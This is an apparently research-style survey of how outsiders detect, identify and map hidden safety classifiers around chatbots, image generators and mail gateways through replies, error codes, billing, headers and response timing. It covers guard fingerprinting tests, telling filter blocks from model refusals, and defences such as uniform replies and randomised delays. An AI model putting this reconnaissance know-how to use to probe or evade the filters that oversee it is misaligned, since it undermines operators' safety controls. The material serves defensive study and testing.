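# Indirect attacks on isolated safety models through side channels, shared inputs and surrogate training

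## What an isolated guard is and where outsiders still touch it

An isolated guard is a defensive machine-learning model that outsiders cannot query directly and whose weights and scores they cannot see. Companies run such models behind chatbots, image generators, mail services and antivirus products, where the guard judges inputs, outputs or files and can block, alter or flag them. The product people use is the main system. Outsiders have black-box access to it if they can send it inputs and see its replies but cannot see its internals. Black-box access to a chatbot does not let outsiders call the filter behind it. But the filter processes what they write and its decisions change what they get back, so information about the filter can leak through the chatbot.

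Some guards are input filters, which read a user's prompt before the main model answers it, and others are output filters, which read the draft answer before the user sees it. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of filters for language models, describes both in the same way. The filter returns "allow" or "block", and after a block the user gets a stock apology instead of the real reply. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) puts one classifier on each side of a chatbot. The follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), uses exchange classifiers, which judge prompt and answer together, and linear probes, very small classifiers that run on the main model's own internal activations. A probe combined with a small separate classifier could be more robust than that classifier alone while cutting computation a hundredfold. A guard may therefore run partly inside the model it protects,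 so "isolated" describes who has access to the guard, regardless of which machine it runs on.

A mail or malware classifier judges a message or file that one person wrote and another will open. A reward model is further removed from the public. It scores answers during training so that the main model learns to produce those that score well, and it need not run once the product is on sale. On screen, a block by the guard can look the same as a refusal, which is the main model's own trained decision not to answer.

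The arrangement fits in one line. Let x be what the user sends and f(x) the main model's draft answer. The visible reply is

r = g(x, f(x))

where g stands for the guard's decision together with the action that follows from it: r equals f(x) if the guard allows the exchange, and a stock message if it blocks. The literature uses various letters for this. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025), g turns the model's output into a compliant text and may be either part of the model or an external module. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), a function F(u, w) takes the prompt u and the output w and returns 1 for a block and 0 for a pass. An input filter decides on x alone. For a mail service f(x) is simply x, since its job is to deliver the message as written. A reward model drops out of the formula at run time, and its influence sits in f, whose parameters it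 helped to shape.

Isolation only prevents outsiders from picking a pair (x, y) and computing g(x, y). It does not stop x from reaching g or r from depending on g, which leaves three points of contact.

- **What outsiders can write.** This is x, and also any other shared input, meaning material that an outsider can write or influence and that the guard reads at run time or in training: a web page that a chatbot fetches, an attachment, a product review in a training set.
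- **What outsiders can see.** This is r, with the error codes, labels and notices that come with it.
- **What the machinery gives off.** Delay, network traffic and traces on shared hardware all belong here.

### One message through a mail gateway

Suppose a supplier emails an invoice, with a document attached and a link to a payment page, to a customer whose mail passes through a filtering gateway. The supplier controls the content of the message, the attachment and the link, and the guard has to read all three. This input is the first point of contact between outsiders and the guard, and a mail filter can't work without it.

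The mail system leaves a trace before the guard judges a message. Many receiving servers use a public record called the Sender Policy Framework (SPF) to check whether the sending machine may send mail for the domain it claims. *Injection Attacks Reloaded* (2022) describes how the receiving server looks up the sender's domain in the domain name system, reads the record and, if the check fails, can fetch an explanation that the domain's owner stored there and include it in the rejection notice. Whoever runs the name server for the supplier's domain can log those lookups.

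The mail server's reply can also reveal the guard's verdict. In IETF's *SMTP* (2025), a draft revision of the internet's mail standard, code 250 means that the server accepts the message and responsibility for delivering it, while code 550 means that it rejects the message on policy grounds. If delivery fails after acceptance, the server normally has to mail a notice back, though the default for hostile content is to send none. The draft permits silently dropping messages only in cases of very high confidence and calls the practice "extremely dangerous", because people rely on mail either arriving or coming back. A mail operator who wants to hide the guard's verdict is therefore working against a norm meant for honest senders, including the supplier.

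Rejections often include a reason. *Shining Light into the Tunnel* (2024) examined spam sent through residential proxies, which are home connections that relay other people's traffic. Servers rejected 76.0% of the mail sessions in which the sender had transmitted a message. The study used the error texts to sort these failures by cause, and attributed 69.49% to content rules, 30.19% to address blocklists and 0.31% to failed authentication. The sample is nearly all spam, so these shares are weak evidence about ordinary mail. The finding matters for the guard because the sender could tell whether the text or the address had caused a rejection.

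If the gateway accepts the invoice, outsiders can observe more signals. Microsoft offers a feature that opens attachments in a virtual environment before delivery, typically within 15 minutes, and a person with a mailbox on the receiving side can see that delay. The gateway also writes its findings into the message headers. Microsoft's *Anti-spam message headers in cloud organizations* lists a spam confidence level, a threat category such as bulk mail, phishing or spoofing, and a code for the filter's verdict, along with fields that only Microsoft's anti-spam team uses. These headers go to the recipient, so a sender who also has an account with the service can read them by sending mail to that account. According to NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, the scores in the headers of another product, Proofpoint Email Protection, were enough to build a copy of its classifier.

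The last trace comes from the payment link. Richards, in *Smart Mail clickthroughs triggered by email security scanners*, a help page for a mailing tool, warns customers that security scanners may open every link right after delivery. If one does, the supplier's click log records a visit that no person made. That visit is evidence that a scanner exists and indicates when it ran.

### Physical and system-level side channels

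A side channel leaks information through how a system is built or run, rather than through its intended output. The term comes from cryptography, where researchers recovered secrets from a device's power consumption or timing even though its mathematics was sound. Power consumption, timing, memory access and electromagnetic emissions have all revealed the weights or architecture of machine learning models. Measuring response time requires only a clock, while some of the other measurements require an instrument on the device or a program on the same processor.

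Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, defined a second kind, which needs no physical signal. They start from the observation that a deployed model never stands alone. Around it are filters on the training data, preprocessors such as the tokenizer that cuts text into units, filters on the output, and filters on the queries. A privacy side channel exists, on their definition, wherever an attacker can probe these components and learn significantly more about the training data or other queries than a similarly capable attacker could learn from the model by itself. (They use "isolated" for that bare model without surroundings, which is nearly the reverse of an isolated guard.)

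The extra leakage arises because filters create dependencies between different people's data. A filter that removes duplicates from a training set deletes one person's document because another person's resembles it. A query filter that keeps a log of everyone's requests, in order to catch an attacker with many accounts, may reject a request because a stranger sent a similar one earlier. In the notation above, the reply to the request at time t becomes

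r_t = g(x_t, f(x_t); x_1, …, x_{t−1})

where the earlier x's belong to other people. The rejection is then evidence about them, and Debenedetti and colleagues confirmed the effect in an experiment where images from a public dataset stood in for users' requests.

Their definition is too narrow for isolated guards. It covers attacks that use the filter to leak data about people, but an outsider may also want to learn about the filter itself, including whether it exists, which model it is, and what it allows or blocks. The two kinds of side channel can also overlap. Debenedetti and colleagues compare their attacks to older ones on encryption that exploited error messages, which are both visible to outsiders and a by-product of how the system runs.

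### Observers and their aims

How much information leaks depends on who is observing. A user of the main system chooses x, sees r and can time the exchange, so the user is usually the best-placed observer. Someone who writes a web page, an email or a file learns less, because the guard reads the text on someone else's behalf and the writer may never see a reply. The writer may see only that an email bounced, a scanner visited or a page stopped appearing in answers.

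A network eavesdropper can passively record the size and timing of packets, even when encryption hides their contents. A tenant of the same hardware, such as another customer of a cloud provider, may be able to observe shared memory or caches. One such cache is the prefix cache, which stores the computation for the opening of a prompt so that the system can reuse it when another prompt begins the same way.

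An outsider's most modest aim is to detect that a guard exists. The next is to identify it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a guard with open weights. If a company deploys such a model unchanged and an outsider works out which one it is, the outsider can download the same weights and compute every score privately, so isolating the guard no longer hides its scores. Identifying a guard with private weights is much less useful. Debenedetti and colleagues let their attacker know which components a system uses, partly because many components have only a few standard implementations, and partly because protection that depends on a secret configuration probably won't last long.

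An outsider may also try to learn the guard's policy, meaning which topics or features lead to a block, or to build a surrogate, which is a model trained on observed examples to imitate the guard's decisions. Learning other people's data is a separate aim, which may matter least to the guard's owner and most to its users. For example, an eavesdropper who wants to know whether the guard blocked a particular person's message doesn't need a copy of the classifier.

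### What isolation does achieve

Isolation hides the scores and other details that a guard can produce alongside its verdict. *HaloGuard 1.0*, for example, outputs a safe-or-unsafe decision, a main policy category, a confidence value for that category and any further categories that apply. An operator needs these to send doubtful cases to human review. An outsider who sees only whether a reply came through gets at most one bit per message.

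A verdict usually carries much less than one bit. If a guard blocks a share p of all messages, its verdict on a random message carries H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) bits. That is about 0.47 bits at a block rate of 10%, and about 0.011 bits at 0.1%, the refusal rate to which *Constitutional Classifiers++* calibrates its systems on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Verdicts on messages close to the guard's borderline carry more, up to one bit.

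A user may not be able to tell whether the guard blocked a prompt, because a refusal from the main model can look like the guard's stock message. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a test of an input filter named Jev, 27 of 250 safe prompts ended without an answer. The filter blocked 24 of them, and the main model refused the other three.

The second gain is that every query has to pass through the main system, which can charge for it, limit the rate, log it and close the account. If the guard is an output filter, the outsider also loses control of half its input, because the main model writes f(x). This makes learning about the guard slower and more visible to the defender, but it doesn't limit what a patient observer can eventually learn.

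### How to read the measurements

Five standard figures describe how well a classifier separates two classes. The counts below come from *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* and cover the filter's decisions on XSTest, a public test set whose safe prompts are written to resemble dangerous ones.

| | Guard blocked | Guard passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts | 181 | 19 | 200 |
| Safe prompts | 24 | 226 | 250 |

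The guard catches 181 of the 200 unsafe prompts, a recall of 90.5%. It wrongly flags 24 of the 250 harmless inputs, a false positive rate of 9.6%. Of its 205 blocks, 181 are correct, a precision of 88.3%. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, is 2PR/(P + R) = 0.89, where 1 is perfect.

Precision depends heavily on the share of inputs that are unsafe. If only one prompt in a hundred were unsafe and both error rates stayed the same, 10,000 prompts would produce about 90 correct blocks and 950 wrong ones, and precision would fall below 9%. This is why operators watch the false positive rate closely. In a worked example in *ConformalGuard* (2026), a false positive rate of 1% sends 500 legitimate emails a day to analysts, and a rate of 1.5% sends 750. A classifier's false positive rate also varies with the test. The filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* wrongly flagged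 1.50% of the chemistry questions in one general test and 26.05% of those in a harder, specialised one.

The first four figures assume a fixed threshold, the score above which the guard blocks. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate, until the guard blocks everything. Such a guard would be useless, but *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* calls it sound because no forbidden output gets past it. It would also leak nothing about its policy, since its decision never varies.

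AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It can't be calculated from the table above, because it requires scores and the table has only verdicts. AUC also applies to an outsider's classifier, such as one an eavesdropper uses to infer from packet timing whether a guard blocked a message. The blocked messages are then the positive cases, and an AUC near 0.5 means the timing revealed almost nothing about which messages were blocked.

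## What replies and error messages reveal about a hidden guard

A guard's block and the main model's refusal can look identical on screen but still differ in details that a program can easily record. An outsider may learn from those details that a guard exists, whether it acts before or after the main model, and in some cases which product it is.

### Signals in a reply

The simplest signal is the status code, the number a web server returns to report how a request went. Code 200 means success, and the server still returns it when the main model refuses in words. If a service returns 200 for most requests but an error whenever a certain topic comes up, something other than the main model is probably blocking those requests.

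The wording of refusals can also point to a guard. A language model generates each refusal, so its phrasing tends to vary with the request, whereas a guard often returns a stored sentence. If ten unrelated requests get exactly the same sentence, it more likely came from a guard, though this isn't certain because models also have stock phrases.

Developers who use a model through its API, the interface for programs, get a structured record, and gaps in that record offer clues about a hidden guard. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* shows a sample record of a blocked request with an empty content field, 412 input tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and zero output tokens. The zero suggests that a guard stopped the request before it reached the main model, though a provider could also withhold a finished draft and leave its tokens out of the count.

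If an answer breaks off, the main model had already begun to write when the block arrived. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes classifiers that stop a reply while it is streaming to the user. An output filter could cause such an interruption, or make a passage appear and then vanish, but so could a slow input filter that runs alongside the main model. These signs are therefore better evidence of when the guard decided than of whether it checks the prompt or the reply.

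A reply may also come from a different model than the one the user chose. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes classifiers that route high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, which is less capable in cybersecurity. If the reply includes the name of the model that wrote it, an outsider can detect the switch by comparing that name with the model requested.

### What providers tell users in 2026

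Much about a hidden guard can be read directly from replies, because Anthropic and OpenAI announce many of their blocks. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, runs classifiers on every request. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) tells developers that a block arrives with status 200 and the stop reason "refusal". The main model's own refusals carry the same stop reason, but a category field distinguishes classifier blocks by naming the classifier responsible. At launch the categories were cybersecurity, biology and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. These details can be missing, in which case the developer learns only that the system declined the request.

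Users of Claude's apps see a notice that the model has switched, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, biology requests currently go to Claude Opus 5 and offensive cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 4.8, so the label alone can reveal the category of the request. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can also trigger the notice.

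A developer's bill can also reveal information about the guard. In June, Bricken and colleagues told developers that a block before any output cost nothing. Anthropic now charges for such blocks if the classifier for biology, frontier model development or distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs) caused them. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and it picked the categories with the lowest false positive rates. Charging makes repeated probing more expensive, but it also lets developers see whether one of these three classifiers caused a block, and it makes users pay when a harmless question, such as one from a biologist, is blocked by mistake.

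OpenAI's notices are vaguer. Its *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that a check may slow a reply or keep content from appearing, and that a notice doesn't by itself mean they broke the rules. Users may see "This content can't be shown". An older version mentioned multiple flags for possible cybersecurity or biological risk, and OpenAI explains that the message can depend on recent account activity, so a user can learn that the safeguards also use earlier requests. Developers whose traffic looks suspicious enough may temporarily lose access to a model, in which case OpenAI returns a dedicated error code, cyber_policy.

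### Telling a block from a refusal

Other services disclose less. In *Behind the Refusal*, Hackett and Garraghan (2026) measured how much an outsider can still infer. Their method assumes black-box access and no prior knowledge of the system. It compares replies to harmless and malicious prompts by their web response (status codes, headers and body structure), wording and timing.

Each run used 40 prompts. Ten harmless ones established how the system normally behaves, and three sets of ten covered prompt injection (text that tries to override a system's instructions), jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety training) and toxic content. Mindgard's *Behind the Refusal* (2026), a summary by the authors' company, explains that each malicious set should activate a guard without making the main model refuse. The method depends on this choice because a system with no guard would also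 treat harmless and malicious prompts differently if its main model refused the malicious ones.

Forty prompts can be enough to reveal a guard with a stock reply, because it leaves a very regular pattern. Suppose that ten of twenty prompts are malicious, and that the same sentence appears in all ten replies to those prompts and in none of the others. If the sentence had nothing to do with the prompts, the chance of that exact split would be 1 in 184,756, the number of ways to choose ten items from twenty. The study used Fisher's exact test, which relies on this kind of count, for signals such as status codes. For continuous signals it used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions.

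The evaluation covered 162 configurations, combining nine guards, six ways of presenting a block and three main models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). The method detected the guard in all of them and reported none in the unguarded controls. It then recorded the signals that accompanied each block and used them to tell blocks from refusals on 100 new prompts, with an average F1 of 98% and perfect separation for five of the nine guards. It also recovered roughly which types of content each guard covered, although one classifier that its vendor describes as a prompt injection detector also gave a weak signal for jailbreaks.

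Two simpler methods did worse. Checking web signals alone detected 67% of the guards, because some ways of presenting a block left those signals unchanged. Using a language model to classify replies by whether a guard had acted detected 86%, but also produced false alarms in 33% of the unguarded controls. With three main models, there may have been only three such controls. If so, the full method's record of no false alarms is also based on three systems.

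Both authors work at Lancaster University and at Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI systems. Mindgard recommends this kind of reconnaissance as part of such tests, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that guards are easy to detect. The authors also built the configurations themselves and chose how the guards blocked requests. Guards could be harder to detect in a live product that combines several of them or varies its block messages. The basic result is still plausible, since a stock reply is regular by design.

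The distinction also matters to defenders, because an operator who credits every refusal to the guard may be paying for one that does little. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) measures this problem directly. Mindgard therefore advises companies to test the whole deployed system and confirm that they can tell the guard's blocks from the main model's refusals.

### Identifying the product

Finding out which guard is in place takes a more specific test. *Peering Behind the Shield* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a short list of guards with public weights. Such guards are popular, with Llama Guard 3 downloaded 335,571 times in March 2025 alone. For each candidate, the researchers computed test texts that this guard wrongly flags as unsafe but other guards and main models treat as harmless. If a system declines these texts, it probably contains the candidate. The test mostly avoids the usual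 confusion between a guard's block and a main model's refusal, because the main model has no reason to refuse.

Yang and colleagues test for input and output guards separately. The input test sends the texts directly to the system. An output guard never receives the user's message alone, so the output test has the main model reproduce the text in its answer. The result therefore depends on how faithfully the model copies the text. Any input guard also checks the text on its way in, so a full check includes both tests.

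A match score turns the result into a decision. Let r be the share of test texts that the system declines and r_t the share that the candidate flags when the researchers query it directly. The score is

MS = (min(r, r_t) / r_t)^λ

with λ = 2 in the experiments, and a score above 0.5 counts as a match. With that exponent, a match means that the system declines the texts at least 71% as often as the candidate would by itself. The formula needs no data on other guards, so the tester can set the threshold without first building a collection of comparison systems.

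The candidates were WildGuard and three versions of Llama Guard. Yang and colleagues built eleven systems for each of two main models, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, one without a guard and ten with a different guard each. Both tests classified every system correctly. In a harder trial, they placed one of five guards, or none, at the input of a Llama 3.1 system and did the same at the output. Accuracy across the 36 combinations was again 1.00.

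The method came closer to failing in some tests. In the output test for Llama Guard 2, a system with Llama Guard 3 scored 0.44, just under the threshold, compared with 0.22 in the input test. In the input test for the original Llama Guard, two Aegis guards, which NVIDIA's researchers had built by further training Llama Guard, scored 1.00 and 0.81. Yang and colleagues count these matches as correct because they aim to find a guard or its derivatives, but this means a match may identify a family of guards rather than an exact product. The method also needs selective test texts. When they used less selective ones for Llama Guard 3, systems with three other guards declined between 78% and 98% of them, compared with 92% for the system that contained Llama Guard 3.

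Perfect accuracy on these systems is little evidence of how well the test would work on a guard that a company trained from scratch. Yang and colleagues did not include rule-based filters or general models instructed to act as moderators among the candidates, and they call a fully proprietary guard a harder problem. Their result mainly concerns operators who deploy a public guard, or a lightly modified one, and rely on outsiders not knowing which. A guard's owner can also use the test to check whether someone else's product contains the guard without permission.

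### Three findings on DALL·E 2 and 3

Live products have also leaked information about their hidden filters through their replies. *Exposing the Guardrails* (Villa, Mirza and Pöpper, 2025) studied OpenAI's image generators DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3. Its findings describe the services as they were then, but the reasoning applies to any product with a hidden filter.

The first leak was in what ChatGPT's servers sent to the browser. When a user asked for an image, a language model rewrote the request into a longer description before DALL·E 3 drew it. The servers sent the rewritten prompt as the model produced it, along with internal messages that the page never displayed. Anyone could read both with the browser's developer tools. The messages included the safety errors that DALL·E 3 returned and showed the stage at which it had rejected a request. They also showed how long each stage took, which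 Villa and colleagues used for their timing analysis. OpenAI's security team acknowledged the report.

The second finding came from sending the same 84 prompts to both products. If DALL·E 3 had inherited DALL·E 2's filter, it should have rejected every prompt that DALL·E 2 rejected.

| | DALL·E 2 accepted | DALL·E 2 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 accepted | 47 | 8 |
| DALL·E 3 rejected | 11 | 18 |

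The eight prompts in the top right cell contradict that, unless DALL·E 3 applied the old filter after rewriting the prompts and the rewriting had removed whatever triggered it. To test this, Villa and colleagues took 100 of the most problematic rewritten prompts that DALL·E 3 had accepted and gave them to DALL·E 2, which rejected 23. So DALL·E 3 wasn't using the old filter after the rewriting either.

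The third finding concerns OpenAI's Moderation API, a public service that flags harmful text and that anyone can query separately. DALL·E 3 accepted 19 of the 363 original prompts that the service flagged, which refutes an outsider's reasonable guess that OpenAI used it as the filter for its image generators. The overall rejection rates look like strong support for that guess, since DALL·E 3 rejected the other 344 flagged prompts (95%) but only 43% of the unflagged ones.

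A single flagged prompt that produced an image would have been enough to refute the guess, because the guess implies that the product blocks every prompt the service flags. Other results are much weaker evidence. A rejected prompt that the service didn't flag proves nothing, since another filter may have rejected it, and even complete agreement could come from two different classifiers that flag similar content.

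The argument assumes that the service and the product judged the same text by the same rule. DALL·E 3's prompt rewriting broke that assumption, so Villa and colleagues also ran the rewritten prompts through the service, which flagged 11 that had produced images. The conclusion for DALL·E 2 is more fragile because it rests on one flagged prompt out of 15. If OpenAI had updated the service between the two queries, that prompt would no longer count as evidence. The test also cannot rule out a private copy of the same classifier with a more lenient threshold, because the public flag reflects only the threshold that OpenAI chose for the service.

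### Fixes and what they cost the user

Villa and colleagues recommend that a provider send the client only the information that the interface needs to work. Users lose nothing when this removes messages that the page never displays, but it can also remove details they find useful. DALL·E 3's rewritten prompt helped people understand why an image looked as it did, and Villa and colleagues would withhold it from both ChatGPT and the API. They would also delete it from the chatbot's context, so that no one can get the chatbot to repeat it, and restore it only when a user asks for a variation of an image. Developers need such details too. Without the category field that Bricken and colleagues describe, an Anthropic customer would have a harder time choosing a suitable model for the retry.

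A provider can also make guard blocks and the main model's refusals look the same, with the same status, fields and wording. It can replace the model's refusals with the guard's stock message, which requires a reliable way to detect refusals and discards any explanation the model gave. Or it can have a model write a fresh refusal after each block, which adds computation and delay. In both cases the provider can keep the true cause in its private logs, but a user with a harmless request no longer knows whether to rephrase it, report a false alarm or try another model. A uniform reply may not be an option where the law requires an explanation.

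Uniform replies also don't hide which requests the guard accepts and which it declines. Declining far more requests would blur this pattern, but it would also turn away more honest users. *FORK* (2026) trains a guard against attackers who learn from its refusals, and requires the guard both to limit disclosure and to let users recover safely after a rejection. Its instructions state that "Rejecting broadly is not a successful defense."

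When Anthropic launched Fable 5, most of its safeguards notified users and switched them to another model, but the safeguard for frontier AI development weakened answers without telling users. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that users could receive deliberately worse answers without knowing. Within days, Anthropic replaced the hidden measure with a visible switch to Opus 4.8, and WinBuzzer (2026) quotes the company's apology: "We made the wrong trade-off". A hidden measure reveals less to an attacker, but it gives users reason to doubt every answer, including those it didn't change.

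Visible notices also expose a guard's mistakes. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that when a user asked Fable 5 "What is protein?", the system visibly downgraded him to a weaker model. The same question later got a normal answer. If the switch had been silent, he would have had little reason to suspect a filter.

Villa and colleagues suggest using the same guard across all of a company's image generators, including the older ones, so that comparing their decisions no longer reveals which filters each contains. The older products may then need extra components to run the newer filter, and their users inherit restrictions written for a more capable model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 doesn't switch models on biology questions because Anthropic judges it less capable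 than Fable 5 of the long research tasks that create the risk, while the newer Opus 5.5 does switch. A common guard would hide this difference, but it would also block biologists on Opus 5 because of a danger that Anthropic doesn't think the model poses. It would also let an outsider study the guard on the cheapest product and apply the results to the most capable one.

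## What response times reveal

Even if a provider gives every block and refusal the same status code and wording, response times can still leak information. An input filter can reject a message before the main model runs, whereas an output filter has to wait for a finished answer. An outsider who times the responses can therefore often tell roughly how far a message got through the system.

*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) gives the total response time of a chatbot with a filter on each side as

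L = T_pf + T_llm + T_rf + 2T_net

where T_pf, T_llm and T_rf are the times that the prompt filter, the main model and the response filter take. T_net is the network delay of calling a filter that runs as an external service. A block by the prompt filter takes only T_pf + T_net. If the main model needs five seconds to write an answer, a block by the response filter arrives at least five seconds after the message does, and a block by a fast prompt filter arrives almost at once.

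How much response times reveal depends on how much slow processing happens between the filters. Villa and colleagues point out that response times are not a useful signal when all the filters run after the main model has finished, because every message then waits for a full answer.

Older security products also leaked information through response times. Schmitt and Schinzel (2012), in *WAFFle*, studied web application firewalls, which check requests to a website against a set of rules. They could tell blocked requests from passed ones with a single timing measurement in more than 95% of cases, and their method also works on firewalls that leave no trace in the reply.

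Timing can also reveal what a guard contains. In *Application-Level Reconnaissance*, Al-Saleh and Crandall examined ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program. ClamAV clears ordinary files quickly and takes a slower path only when some of their bytes resemble a known virus signature, so the scan time depends on which signatures are in its database. The researchers built harmless test files for each day's new signatures and scanned them before and after adding those signatures. The scan times differed noticeably on all but 10 of the days. Scan times could therefore show an outsider how recently someone had updated their antivirus.

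### Timing DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3

Villa and colleagues applied this idea to OpenAI's image generators. They began with 25 words that DALL·E 2 rejected and an altered spelling of each. They alternated between the two versions so that changes in server load would affect both, and took the median response time over repeated requests. DALL·E 2 rejected every original word within 0.25 seconds. It took longer than that to reject each altered spelling, and those times varied much more.

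The response times probably reflect a blocklist, a list of forbidden words that takes almost no time to search, followed by a slower filter that caught what the list missed. The second filter may have compared a numerical representation of the prompt with known harmful content, but the timings weren't enough to determine how it worked.

DALL·E 3's fastest rejection took about 1.07 seconds, compared with less than 0.14 seconds for DALL·E 2. This suggests either that DALL·E 3 rewrote the prompt before any filter checked it, or that its first filter was slower. DALL·E 3 also sometimes rejected a prompt and later accepted the same one, which fits the first explanation, since a language model may rewrite a prompt differently each time.

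Across 3,329 requests to DALL·E 3's API, most rejections arrived within five seconds. A small cluster arrived at around 12.5 seconds, slightly after the most common time for a successful image. Villa and colleagues concluded that a filter was probably inspecting the finished image.

The researchers could measure the stages separately in ChatGPT because internal messages sent to the browser marked the end of each prompt revision. In 362 trials with harmless image descriptions, a cutoff of 4.8 seconds separated prompt revision times from image generation times with an F1 of 0.99, misclassifying five prompt revisions and no image generations. The researchers then collected 40 errors. All the "content policy" and rate-limit errors came before the cutoff, and all the errors that reported an issue with image generation came after it. They attributed the early content errors to a text filter and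 the late errors to an image filter.

The evidence is weaker for the image filter than for the blocklist. Forty errors is a small sample, and the internal message behind the late ones was only that DALL·E had experienced an error while generating images. An ordinary technical fault could have produced the same message at the same point.

OpenAI's own statements support part of what Villa and colleagues inferred. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* lists refusals by ChatGPT and classifiers that check the prompt. The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* reports that in OpenAI's tests with 500 prompts designed to produce images of famous people, an output classifier rejected 29.0%. An image filter therefore existed, but OpenAI has not confirmed the inferred order of stages and has acknowledged only the leak of internal messages.

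OpenAI removed both models from its programming interface on May 12, 2026, as Notebookcheck reports, so nobody can repeat the measurements there.

### How many measurements an observer needs

Response times vary with server load and network traffic, so an observer usually has to average several of them. Suppose the observer times n messages of each of two kinds. The true average times differ by Δ, and individual times scatter around each average with a standard deviation of σ. The difference between the two measured averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To detect a real gap 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap, the observer needs Δ to be 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors. Solving for n gives

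n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/Δ²

With σ = 200 ms and Δ = 50 ms, an observer would need n = 251 messages of each kind. But n depends heavily on Δ, and *Safety Beyond the Interface* cites delays of 4 to 1,430 ms per turn for different guard models. With the same noise, an observer would need 39,200 messages of each kind to detect a difference of 4 ms, while a single pair would probably be enough to detect a difference of 1,430 ms.

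The gap on DALL·E 2 was also easy to detect. Villa and colleagues report a t-statistic of −8.31 with 48 degrees of freedom for the blocklist experiment, which corresponds to 25 medians in each group and a gap of about 2.35 standard deviations. By the formula, about three medians in each group would have been enough to detect it.

One defence is to add a random delay. A delay drawn uniformly between 0 and D adds D²/12 to the variance σ². The table shows the effect on the 50 ms example.

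| Random delay | Total standard deviation | Messages of each kind | Average extra wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 ms | 251 | 0 s |
| 0 to 1,000 ms | 351 ms | 774 | 0.5 s |
| 0 to 2,000 ms | 611 ms | 2,342 | 1 s |
| 0 to 5,000 ms | 1,457 ms | 13,318 | 2.5 s |

A delay of up to one second only triples the number of messages the observer needs. At one message every ten seconds, the measurement would take 4.3 hours instead of 1.4. Longer delays are more effective, because the number of messages needed grows roughly with the square of the maximum delay, but users notice them.

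The table also assumes that the observer compares averages. Villa and colleagues note that a late filter still has a higher minimum response time than an early one, because a random delay can lengthen a response but never shorten it. If response times were otherwise constant and the random delay were spread evenly over one second, the observer would need 59 messages for a 95% chance that at least one was delayed by less than 50 ms. With a delay of up to five seconds, the observer would need 299 messages, far fewer than the 13,318 needed to compare averages. Ordinary noise raises these numbers, but much of it comes from queues and congestion, which also only add time.

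Researchers still propose random delays. *Enhanced Outsourced and Secure Inference for Tall Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) suggests adding between 0.5 and 1 second so that a client can't tell how deep into a decision tree a search went. It also considers throttling clients, which makes it slower to collect many timing measurements.

*Weaponizing the Exit* (2026) describes a timing leak in neural networks that stop early on easy inputs. Their response time reveals where they stopped. Adding random computation lowered the attack's F1 score but also reduced the speed gain that early stopping is meant to provide.

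### Delays that match successful replies

Villa and colleagues propose a better scheme. When a filter rejects a request, the server draws a time at random from the distribution of successful response times and holds the rejection until that time has passed. A blocklist rejection ready after 0.2 seconds might go out after 11 seconds, a plausible time for a finished image. The user still learns that the system rejected the request, but the delay should no longer show which filter rejected it.

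The server needs a good model of successful times for this to work. The researchers fitted standard curves to their measurements and checked each fit with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. In the table below, D is the gap this test measures between the curve and the data, not a delay.

| System | Best-fitting curve | D | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | Log-normal | 0.0629 | 0.894 |
| DALL·E 3, programming interface | Gamma | 0.0447 | 0.190 |
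| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | Gamma | 0.0626 | 0.108 |

A high p-value means that the test found no evidence against the curve, which doesn't show that the curve is right. The first and third rows have almost the same D but very different p-values, so the DALL·E 2 result reflects a smaller sample rather than a closer fit. If the researchers fitted and tested each curve on the same data, the p-values are also somewhat too high. An operator could avoid the problem by drawing from a log of response times from recent successful requests instead of a curve.

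The scheme has other weak points. If the image filter rejects a picture after 13 seconds but the server has drawn a time of 9 seconds, the server can't send the rejection on schedule. Rejections by the image filter would therefore be slower on average than successful replies. The operator could send those rejections without added delay, since a successful image passes through the same filter and takes about as long. Successful times also depend on the request and on server load, so a time drawn from the overall distribution may be implausible for a particular prompt. Villa and colleagues expect rejections to become "statistically indistinguishable" from successes, but they didn't test the scheme against an observer who adapts to it.

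The delay inconveniences people whose requests the filter rejects, including those it rejects by mistake. They may wait ten seconds or more for a result the server had almost immediately. The delay uses little computing power, because the server is only waiting.

*FeatureBleed* (2026), which studies timing leaks from AI accelerator hardware, proposes a stricter alternative in which each response is held until the worst-case processing time has passed. This removes the timing variation completely, and most of the extra energy it uses is idle power. But every user then waits as long as the slowest request takes, and a chatbot could no longer show its answer as the model writes it. *Mirage* (2026) uses a narrower form of padding for cache leaks, delaying fast replies so that they look like slow ones.

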